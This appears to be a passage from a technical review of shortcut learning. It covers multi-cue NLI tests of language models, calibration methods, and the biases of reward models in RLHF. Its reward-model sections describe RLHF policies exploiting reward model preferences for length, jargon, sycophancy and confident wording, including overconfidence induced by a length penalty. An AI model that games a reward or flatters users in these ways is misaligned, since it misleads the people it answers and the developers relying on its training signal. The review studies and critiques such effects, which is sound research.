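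The test also made discovery easier than usual, because the researchers knew there were two cues to look for. Taking the top two keywords doesn't always produce two different cues. On a dataset of young and old faces, the three highest-ranked keywords for "young" were "woman", "hair" and "dress", all related to gender. On Waterbirds, the top three for land birds were "forest", "leaves" and "green", which all describe the same background.

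CHORD's test with several attributes used CREMA-D, a set of recordings in which actors express six emotions. Li, Liu and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0, a speech transformer, without information about the speakers, then calculated worst-group accuracy under five definitions of the groups.

| Groups defined by emotion and | Standard training | CHORD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sex | 62.0 | 66.7 |
| Race, two categories | 61.5 | 69.6 |
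| Age, two categories | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| Age, four categories | 52.6 | 64.5 |
| Sex and race together | 59.5 | 64.9 |

CHORD improved all five scores, so no gain under one definition worsened the score under another. But the definitions overlap and cover only three attributes. A group may also score low because its speech is harder to classify, not because the model uses the speaker's sex or age as a shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues don't claim that CHORD found each shortcut separately.

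They also trained group DRO models with labels for one attribute at a time. Group DRO with race labels lowered the average of the five scores from 59.6% to 55.2%, and even the score for race dropped. These results come from single runs without tuning, so they are weak evidence against group DRO.

ShortcutProbe's closest equivalent to a test with several shortcuts is its experiment on chest X-rays, where the groups combine three categories of race with two of gender. ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 75.0%. The method worked best with K = 6 directions, and *ShortcutProbe* notes that this equals the number of "spurious attributes" in the data. The match may be a coincidence, because the six are combinations of only two attributes. If race and gender each shift the features independently, as few as three directions could describe all six combinations. The experiment scores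 the combinations together, so it doesn't measure reliance on race and gender separately.

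## Language models and reward models facing several shortcuts together, 2025 and 2026

The methods described so far correct a model trained for one labelled task. Many language models now receive their task in a prompt instead, and most users can't retrain them. Reward models, which score another model's answers during training, add a further difficulty because that model learns to produce whatever scores highly. Work from 2025 and 2026 tests both kinds of model with several cues present.

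### Five cues in one pair of sentences

*Benchmarking and Pushing the Multi-Bias Elimination Boundary of LLMs* (Sun, Kan and colleagues, 2025) introduces an NLI test in which every item contains five cues that all suggest the same answer. The labels are *entailment* (the hypothesis follows from the premise), *contradiction* (it conflicts with the premise) and *neutral* (neither).

They first checked which answer each cue favours. For sentence length, they took 3,000 pairs with equal numbers of the three labels, in which the hypothesis was more than five words shorter than the premise. ChatGPT-4o-latest, a version of the model OpenAI released in 2024, answered "entailment" for 43.7% of them instead of 33.3%. With longer hypotheses it favoured "neutral", at 40.1%. The benchmark uses five features that pushed the model towards "entailment":

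- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- The word overlap between the sentences is above 0.8.
- Their similarity in meaning, as measured by BERTScore, is above 0.88.
- One of the sentences contains a speculative word, such as "might" or "could".
- The premise names an occupation held mostly by men, and the hypothesis refers to a man.

In one item, the premise begins "Morgan is a scholar, visiting the park regularly to enjoy nature and unwind" and ends "usually along a shaded path". The hypothesis is "He might visit the park regularly to enjoy nature and unwind". The hypothesis is seven words shorter than the premise and shares nine of its eleven words with it, counting "visit" and "visiting" as the same word. But the correct label is "neutral" because the premise doesn't give Morgan's gender.

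Sun and colleagues generated such items from templates, using 30 unisex names, 87 occupations and six speculative words. They got 200 pairs of verb phrases from ChatGPT-4o-latest, and three of the researchers checked each pair. In items with the other two labels, the premise itself calls the person "he". The 2025 version has 12,000 items, split equally among the three labels.

Some labels are debatable. All the neutral items depend on the missing gender, and a reader who takes "he" to mean Morgan could reasonably answer "entailment" without using any of the five cues. In one contradiction item, a trader says that delivering 30 food boxes would provide holiday meals, but only 11 boxes arrive. The hypothesis that he "would organize holiday meals after delivering 30 food boxes" arguably restates his claim rather than contradicting the premise. A human score, like the one McCoy and colleagues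 collected for HANS, would show how many of the errors come from such ambiguities.

### One cue compared with five

The table gives the accuracy of four models that received only an instruction and the sentence pair. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, and Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in 2025. HANS is the test with one controlled cue. Guessing scores 50% on HANS but 33.3% on the new benchmark, so the last two columns rescale each score to put guessing at 0% and a perfect score at 100%.

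| Model | MNLI | HANS | Five cues | HANS, adjusted | Five cues, adjusted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 84.5 | 83.8 | 49.1 | 68 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 40.8 | 51 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.5 | 75.4 | 38.0 | 51 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.9 | 80.8 | 34.2 | 62 | 1 |

The drop remains large after this adjustment. The models erred much more often on neutral and contradiction items than on entailment items, as expected if the cues push them towards "entailment". A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3%, almost exactly Qwen3-8B's result.

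HANS and the new benchmark also differ in their sentences and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of cues. A better control would use the same templates and remove one cue at a time, which would also show whether the effects of the five cues add up or whether one of them, such as the gender cue, causes most of the errors.

Sun and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, but that relying on scale would be too expensive. The evidence on scale is weak because the four models come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, did better than Llama 3.1, with 70 billion. Qwen3-8B also overtook Llama 3.1 when the prompt included three solved examples from MNLI, scoring 43.3% against 42.1%.

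The prompt asks only for one of the three labels and doesn't tell the model to reason first, so these results can't show whether reasoning at length would help. Writing out the steps might lead a model to notice that Morgan's gender is missing, but it might also lead it to justify the answer the cues suggest.

The work appeared at a conference in July 2026 under a new title, *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have become more robust to single cues but that combinations of cues still mislead them. They also repeated the single-cue tests on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The table shows how often the model gave each answer, in percent. Each label is correct for a third of the pairs.

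| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shorter hypothesis | 39.4 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Speculative word | 39.5 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| High word overlap | 43.1 | 21.4 | 35.4 |
| Man, mostly male occupation | 58.9 | 6.3 | 34.8 |
| Man, mostly female occupation | 36.0 | 6.3 | 57.7 |

GPT-5.1 has a weaker preference for "entailment" with shorter hypotheses than ChatGPT-4o-latest, which fits the claim of progress on single cues. The gender cue still has a strong effect. GPT-5.1 rarely answered "neutral" for either type of occupation, and changing the type moved about 23% of its answers between "entailment" and "contradiction". An ambiguous "he" could explain some of the missing "neutral" answers, but not this shift. These figures are for a model from late 2025 and may not hold for models from late 2026.

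### Corrections at inference

A user who can't retrain a model can still adjust its answers. Sun and colleagues tested four existing methods of this kind:

- *Domain-context calibration* measures which labels the model prefers when the input is a string of random words from the test data, then corrects for that preference.
- *Batch calibration* estimates the preference from the model's average scores over a batch of real inputs.
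- *UniBias* finds and switches off attention heads and other internal components that favour particular labels.
- *Causal-guided active learning* (CAL) automatically collects examples that reveal a shortcut, describes the pattern behind them, and uses both to correct the model.

The last two methods need access to the model's internals, so Sun and colleagues couldn't apply them to ChatGPT-4o-latest. Without solved examples in the prompt, the best of the available methods raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on the five-cue benchmark, depending on the model, but by at most 3.2 points on HANS.

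The gains are probably larger on the harder test because all five of its cues favour "entailment", which is correct for only a third of the items. Any method that makes a model choose "entailment" less often can therefore raise the score, even if it doesn't change how the model handles the sentences.

### CMBE: subtracting the estimated effect of the cues

The 2025 version also proposed a correction, *causal effect estimation-guided multi-bias elimination* (CMBE). It treats a model's answer probabilities as the total effect of the sentences' meaning and the cues, then subtracts the cues' estimated effect. CMBE leaves the model's parameters unchanged but needs its output probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

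The first step estimates the effect of each cue b separately. It averages the model's label probabilities over examples that contain b but none of the other cues, with equal numbers of each label. Without any effect from the cue, this average P̄_b should be close to the uniform distribution U, which gives each label a third. The estimated effect is the difference:

E_b = P̄_b − U

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of cues, so CMBE doesn't measure each combination. It assumes that effects add up, with a weight λ_b for each type of cue. It chooses the weights so that the corrected probabilities average out to U over m further examples, each of which contains at least two cues:

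(1/m) Σⱼ (Pⱼ − Σ_b λ_b E_b) = U

Here Pⱼ is the model's output for example j, and the inner sum covers the cues in that example. At inference, a program detects the cues in a new item, and CMBE subtracts their weighted effects from the model's probabilities.

In an invented example, the average probabilities for short hypotheses are 43.3% for entailment, 23.3% for neutral and 33.3% for contradiction, so the estimated effect of short length is +10, −10 and 0 points. Suppose the effect of word overlap is +12, −12 and 0 points, and the weights are 0.5 for length and 0.75 for overlap. The combined effect is +14, −14 and 0 points. If the model gives an item with both cues probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, subtracting the combined effect gives 41%, 49% and 10%, and the answer changes from "entailment" to "neutral".

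CMBE's estimates are less reliable than its causal terms suggest. It compares averages instead of changing a cue and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed, so E_b also includes the effect of anything else the selected examples have in common. The main experiments used only 15 examples per cue, so chance could move the average by several points.

The second equation also doesn't determine the weights. It has one part for each of the three labels, but probabilities always sum to 1, so only two parts are independent. Four known cues require four weights, so many different sets of weights satisfy the equation. The paper gives no rule for choosing among them.

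Sun and colleagues tested CMBE with three or four of the five cues known in advance and never included the gender cue. The table gives accuracy on the five-cue benchmark, without solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | No correction | Best earlier method | CMBE, three cues known | CMBE, four cues known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 49.1 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
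| Gemma 3 27B | 40.8 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 54.8 |

Accuracy on MNLI changed by no more than 0.3 points. With four known cues, CMBE did better than every earlier method on all four models, though its lead on ChatGPT-4o-latest was only about a point. Its lead of 14.5 points on Qwen3-8B shrank to 3.2 when the prompt included solved examples.

However, the benchmark can't show that CMBE removes several shortcuts. Every item contains the same five cues, so for a given model CMBE subtracts the same three numbers from the probabilities of all 12,000 items. On this test it amounts to a fixed penalty on "entailment", and a well-chosen penalty that ignored the cues would do just as well. A test in which the cues vary from item to item, and sometimes favour different answers, would distinguish CMBE from such a penalty.

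The abstract of the 2026 version presents the benchmark and the poor results of existing methods, but no longer mentions CMBE.

### Reward models and preference data

A *reward model* gives an answer a numerical score. Developers usually make one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a single number, then training it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one. If the answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is better is

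P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains another language model, the *policy*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The preference data record which answer people chose but not why, so the reward model may learn to favour length, formatting or flattery instead of quality. The policy can exploit any of these shortcuts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, *sycophancy* (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. It tested four transformer reward models, two built on Gemma 2 (2 and 27 billion parameters) and two on Llama 3 models (3 and 8 billion). All four were trained on the same collection of preference data.

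That collection partly explains the preferences. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose an answer formatted as a list over one that wasn't 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time.

For each cue, Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers to 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the result to remove it again. The researchers compared these two versions with each other, not with the original, so that incidental effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged every pair.

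The results are reported as *skew*, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the cue higher, and *miscalibration*, the share in which its choice differs from that of the majority of the human judges. Skew should be close to the human rate, which may not be 50% because a list, for example, is sometimes the better format. For sycophancy, the models' skew was close to the human rate, but their miscalibration was still 40.6%.

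The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of the pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. Miscalibration was above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five cues, the correlation between a cue's presence and the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar problems as judges. They preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

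### Training pairs that penalise a cue

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models with *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds training pairs in which the cue appears in the worse answer:

1. Label the answers in the existing preference data for the presence of the cue.
2. Select pairs in which neither answer has it.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the cue.
4. Fine-tune the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one.

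Each cue required 500 to 1,000 new pairs. For lists and jargon, the researchers also added 250 examples from ordinary conversations to avoid training only on unusual data.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.5, but adding jargon to the rejected answer raises its score to 2.6. The reward model then gives the correct preference a probability of 0.35, for a loss of 1.04. If training removes the effect of jargon, the rejected answer's score returns to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.47. If training goes further and makes jargon lower the score by one point, to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.20. Because the jargon is always in the worse answer in the new pairs, training can keep reducing the loss after the effect of jargon reaches zero.

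The table shows how much each measure changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative values for miscalibration are improvements.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
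| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. It fell slightly for lists and sycophancy, although the intervals for both changes include zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before the training, the models preferred lists about as often as people did and sycophantic answers somewhat less often, so reducing these preferences moved them away from human judgement.

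Each of these increases occurred in the same cue that was being trained against, so they are not the shortcut amplification found in image models. The published results don't include the effect of training against one cue on the other four, so they can't show whether correcting length, for example, made jargon more influential.

One experiment trained against three cues together, with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. The reductions for length and jargon were close to those from training against each cue separately, while the reduction for vagueness was somewhat smaller. The average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped by about 0.9%. The three corrections were therefore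 compatible, but the experiment doesn't show what happened to lists and sycophancy, which the training didn't address.

### Making the reward independent of a cue

Another approach changes the training loss and needs no rewritten answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by the cue, such as their length, and penalise differences between the bins in how rewards are distributed. If r₊ and r₋ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, the loss is the average of

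−log σ(r₊ − r₋) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

Here σ is the function used above to convert score differences into probabilities, Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and the sum is over all pairs of bins. MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, measures how far apart two distributions are. The *unconditional* version applies the penalty to all answers together. The *conditional* version applies it separately to the preferred and the rejected answers, so it does not penalize a difference that arises only because one bin contains more preferred answers.

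Wang and colleagues tested sycophancy, length, sentiment cues in reviews, and demographic discrimination, all with Llama 3 8B. In the sycophancy test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of the training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They then trained a policy on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.7% of the questions. The unconditional penalty lowered this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

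The four problems had separate datasets and models, so good results on all of them don't mean that one model can avoid all four shortcuts. Only the discrimination test measured several attributes in the same model. Its scores estimate how much a person's gender, race and age affect the model's decisions, so lower is better. The table shows the scores for cases where the text implies the attribute without stating it.

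| Reward model | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

The conditional penalty reduced the average, but the effect of gender increased by almost half, which the average alone would not show. This increase may not be reliable because the comparison has no margin of error. The unconditional penalty improved all three scores.

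Later methods address more than length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests for sycophancy, but mainly compares its method with just two other reward models, because the remaining alternatives were designed mostly for length or had no public code. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's features into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. On mathematical problems, the model's average reward barely changed with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bands. The model was also less sensitive to sycophancy in open-ended dialogue. Because length and sycophancy were tested on different tasks, the results don't show how the two interact.

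### Removing several directions from a finished reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct reward models without further training. They collect the last layer's feature vectors for answers with and without a cue, and take the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as the cue's direction p. They then remove that direction from every feature vector h before the model computes the reward:

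h′ = h − (p · h) p

For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. When there are several cues, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another, then removes them all.

The tests covered four recent transformer reward models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, and an older one built on DeBERTa. The older model favoured long answers, but several of the newer ones penalised them and sometimes rated a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

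All five models also favoured confident wording. Accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Removing one direction for each problem reduced the length effect and the penalty for doubt and, in some models, the effect of an answer's position in a list.

Removing the directions for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. This indicates that the combined correction does little damage overall, but the average doesn't show whether each correction still works when the others are active.

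Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model answered correctly, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this preference without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The features for agreeing and for being correct evidently overlap too much for one direction to separate them.

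### A length penalty that increased overconfidence

The clearest evidence that correcting one cue can worsen another comes from training a policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used the Llama 3.1 8B reward model from the previous study to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token in an answer:

r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

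They compared λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs of each. The table shows averages for λ = 0 (no penalty) and λ = 8 (the strongest penalty). Discrimination is the probability that the policy outputs a higher confidence for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.72 | 0.65 |
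| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. RLHF without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change significantly.

Expressing doubt takes tokens, so with λ = 8 a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model deducts for sounding unsure. Overconfidence may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. Shorter answers may also leave the policy less room to work towards the right answer.

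In this experiment, the policy came to exploit the reward model's preference for confident wording more strongly. The preference itself can't have grown, because the reward model didn't change. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern *reward bias substitution* and prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't detect it reliably.

The reason is that RLHF usually includes a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, π₀. The best policy for a reward r then gives an answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The result therefore depends on which combinations of cues the starting model tends to produce.

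Suppose a reward model adds one point if an answer is long and one if it is confident, and β = 0.5. One starting model writes long confident, long hedged, short confident and short hedged answers equally often. Another writes only long hedged and short confident answers, also equally often. The table shows the share of confident answers after training.

| Starting model | Original reward | Reward for length removed |
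|---|---:|---:|
| All four combinations | 88% | 88% |
| Long hedged or short confident | 50% | 88% |

In the second case, the two kinds of answer originally earned one point each. Removing the reward for length leaves only the confident answers with a point, so their share rises from 50% to 88%. Any test that scores the reward model on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the reward model is the same. The theorem shows more generally that no score on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

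Checking for substitution means examining the trained policy's answers and measuring the other cues as well as the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting models. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out substitution. The results for 12 of the methods showed that the policy's answers improved, but did not fully cover the other cues.

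In a re-test, an earlier method for correcting length bias reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. This pooled figure can mislead, because a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within single prompts, the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

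Cues can also be linked, which makes the side effects of removing one hard to predict. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour sycophantic answers, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

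*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) calculates rewards from a rubric of named behaviours, each with its own coefficient, so developers can see and change how much each behaviour counts. The coefficient for sycophancy was positive, even though the written principles behind the preference labels discouraged it. Penalising sycophancy made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions. But the proof by Lamparth and colleagues also covers rewards based on rubrics, so a policy trained on the edited reward would still need checks for length and confidence.

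## Whether gains hold up in re-tests and reach new shortcuts

Developers tested most of the methods described so far on shortcuts they already had in mind. Someone with new data also needs *carry-over*, or improvement on a shortcut that the method was not designed for, trained against or tuned on. Training data alone can't guarantee carry-over, and few experiments measure it directly. Even the gains on familiar shortcuts change considerably when other researchers repeat the experiments.

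### Why training data cannot identify the core feature

Suppose a classifier is trained only on round red objects, labelled A, and square blue objects, labelled B.

| Object | Training label | Correct label if shape is core | Correct label if colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, red | A | A | A |
| Square, blue | B | B | B |
| Round, blue | Not in the data | A | B |
| Square, red | Not in the data | B | A |

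A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour both fit every training example, and more examples of the same two kinds would not favour either rule. A method that makes the classifier ignore colour helps if shape is the core feature but does harm if colour is the core feature.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed in *ZIN* that the problem remains when the features predict the label imperfectly and the data come from several *environments*, or sources that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation. Their example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂. Two different processes could have produced the data. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

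| Process | Core feature | X₁ matches, environments 1 and 2 | X₂ matches, environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X₁ | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Second | X₂ | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

If the two environments are the same size and nobody records which environment each example came from, the pooled data from the two processes have the same distribution. In both, X₁ matches the label 75% of the time, X₂ matches it 85% of the time, and both match it 63.75% of the time. A learning algorithm therefore produces the same classifier for both processes, and that classifier fails on new data from at least one of them.

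In the general theorem, core features are the direct causes of the label. The theorem implies that, for any pooled dataset of this kind, a different process could have generated exactly the same data with a different set of core features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

Lin and colleagues confirmed the example with coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. The pooled training data have the same statistics in both. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

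| Method | Environment labels | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trained on the core feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| Standard training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Standard training relied mostly on colour, the better predictor, which happened to be the right feature to use in the second dataset. EIIL treats whatever its reference network relies on as the shortcut, so it suppressed colour in both datasets. Only invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment, did well on both, and it was given the environment labels.

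### Assumptions that make the problem solvable

A method without such labels can still succeed if its assumption about the data is true. EIIL, LfF and JTT assume that their first network relies mainly on the shortcut. Other methods assume that spurious features vary more between clusters of examples than core features do. Methods for known shortcuts instead rely on the user to name them. One reason Li and colleagues gave for limiting Last Layer Ensemble to known shortcuts is that shortcuts can't be removed without assumptions.

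Lin and colleagues propose a compromise in which each example comes with some additional information, such as the time or place of recording. Their method, also called ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into environments. The objective is

R(f) + λ Σₖ [Rₖ(f) − Rₖ(fₖ)]

R(f) is the average loss of a classifier f, and Rₖ(f) is the part from environment k. The classifier fₖ uses the same features as f but is fitted to environment k alone. If fₖ does better than f in environment k, the link between the features and the label differs between environments, and the penalty grows. Training adjusts the features and f to minimise the objective, and the environments and the fₖ to maximise it.

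In the first process above, a classifier that uses only X₂ gives its answer a probability of 85% in both environments. Separate classifiers for each environment could use 80% and 90%, which would lower the cross-entropy loss by 0.010. A classifier that uses only X₁ has no penalty because its accuracy is 75% in both environments. But X₂ has the lower average loss, 0.42 against 0.56, so X₁ gives a lower objective value only if λ is above about 14.

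The method still depends on an assumption, which is now that the additional information is related to how the correlation varies. If the time of recording is unrelated, for example, splitting the data by time reveals nothing. If the algorithm could split the examples without restriction, it could put those where X₁ matches the label in one environment and the rest in another, which would make the core feature look unstable too.

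### From stylised photographs to drawings

A gain should carry over more easily to another version of the same cue than to a new shortcut. Last Layer Ensemble trains on the same style transfer that Stylized ImageNet uses, so the renditions in ImageNet-R are the harder test of whether it reduces reliance on texture. Li and colleagues reported the accuracy gaps on both datasets.

| Model | Stylized ImageNet gap | Change | ImageNet-R gap | Change |
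|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, standard training | −69.4 | | −56.2 | |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | −61.0 | +8.4 | −54.9 | +1.3 |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | −65.2 | | −47.1 | |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | −58.8 | +6.4 | −45.0 | +2.1 |
| ViT-L/16, MAE | −62.5 | | −36.5 | |
| With Last Layer Ensemble | −56.3 | +6.2 | −34.6 | +1.8 |

The gain on ImageNet-R was between a sixth and a third of the gain on Stylized ImageNet. On ResNet-50, it was also no larger than the gain from AugMix, a general augmentation method that doesn't target texture. Simpler uses of style transfer did better. Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone narrowed the ImageNet-R gap to −53.2, and training a single last layer on all the augmentations narrowed it to −52.6.

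The shift classifier may explain why the full method did worse, because a pencil drawing resembles none of the augmentations it was trained to recognise. If it classifies the drawing as an ordinary photograph, the method relies on a layer that was not trained on altered textures. The classifier would then make results worse on a new test, even though it is the component that helps most on the familiar ones.

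These results concern a new form of a named shortcut, but Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) test across different shortcuts in *BiasFlow*. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a watermark on half of the training images, with and without a penalty called BFR. For each class, BFR computes the average feature vector of images with the cue, μ₁, and of images without it, μ₀. It adds λ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²/d, averaged over the classes, to the loss, where d is the number of features. The table gives accuracy in percent.

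| Test images | Standard training | With BFR against the watermark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| With a watermark | 52.6 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 36.5 |
| Stylised | 52.1 | 53.2 |
| Background from the same class | 87.2 | 87.3 |
| Background from a random class | 80.7 | 81.3 |

The penalty improved results on the watermark by 23 points but barely changed them for texture or background. Its benefit therefore did not carry over to these shortcuts, and the penalty did not amplify them.

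The size of the watermark gain is harder to trust because the standard model lost 23 points to a watermark even though half of its training images had one. By contrast, Li and colleagues cut the loss to under six points by retraining only the last layer on watermarked images. The stylised test also can't be the usual one, because ResNet-50 scores about 7% on that.

### Seven attributes in CelebA

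Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, used a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs and compared methods on seven attributes of the images. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR) had labels for gender only, so their results on the other six attributes test whether gains carry over beyond the labelled one.

The study's own method, PRUSC, receives no attribute labels at all. It relies on the observation that examples with the same incidental feature tend to lie close together in a trained network's feature space:

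1. It sorts the training examples into eight clusters by their features.
2. It selects about a tenth of them, with equal numbers from each class. The selection includes examples that lie in a cluster dominated by another class.
3. It learns which of the network's weights to keep, usually about half. The loss rewards similar features for examples of the same class in different clusters, and different features for examples in the same cluster.
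4. It fine-tunes the remaining network on the selected examples.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy for each attribute, calculated from the published group scores. The second column shows how strongly each attribute correlates with gender, which Deng and colleagues report for four of the attributes.

| Attribute | Correlation with gender | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR | PRUSC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
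| Gender | 1.00 | 50.2 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Beard | – | 37.5 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 89.6 |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 79.4 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Heavy make-up | 0.68 | 79.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 88.9 |
| Age | 0.44 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| Pale skin | 0.08 | 83.5 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 |
| Big nose | – | 85.8 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 89.4 |

Group DRO improved six of the seven scores when trained with labels for one attribute, but the largest gains were in attributes that track gender. The network with standard training did worst on blond people with beards, who are presumably almost all men, and the test set has only 64 of them. It correctly classified 78.5% of women who weren't blond, 79.4% of people with lipstick who weren't blond and 79.6% of those with heavy make-up. These three groups are largely the same people, so their scores measure the same shortcut. Le and colleagues acknowledge that correlated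 attributes explain the improvement on groups the methods were not trained for.

Pale skin is a better test because it is almost unrelated to gender. Group DRO gained 4.0 points there, but the gain is only 0.3 points, from 87.1% to 87.4%, in another table in the same study. DFR's scores for age, pale skin and nose size all fell.

Age is the only attribute on which all three methods did worse than standard training. The drop came from older people who weren't blond. The standard network classified 90.9% of them correctly, compared with 84.5% for group DRO and 81.4% for PRUSC. Grey hair could explain this, since it can look blond. A network that relies on gender would still label grey-haired men correctly, but without that reliance it would mislabel some of them as blond. This would be the same offsetting effect as in Alavi's linear model, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm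 it.

The drop also qualifies the claim that PRUSC improves on standard training for every attribute. That claim is based on accuracy in the group with the fewest training images, but the drop for age was in a different group.

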